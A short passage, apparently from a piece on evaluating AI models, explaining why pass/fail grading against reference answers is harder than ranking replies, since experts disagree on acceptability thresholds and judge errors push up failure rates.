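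The main difficulty is agreeing on the reference answers. Experts who can easily choose the better of two replies may disagree about how good a reply must be to be acceptable, and they would have to settle this for every prompt. Judges' mistakes would also matter more than they do in a ranking. If a judge wrongly rejects one good answer in a hundred, even a perfect model would fail a limit of one loss in a thousand, so the evaluator would need several judges to recheck every losing answer.
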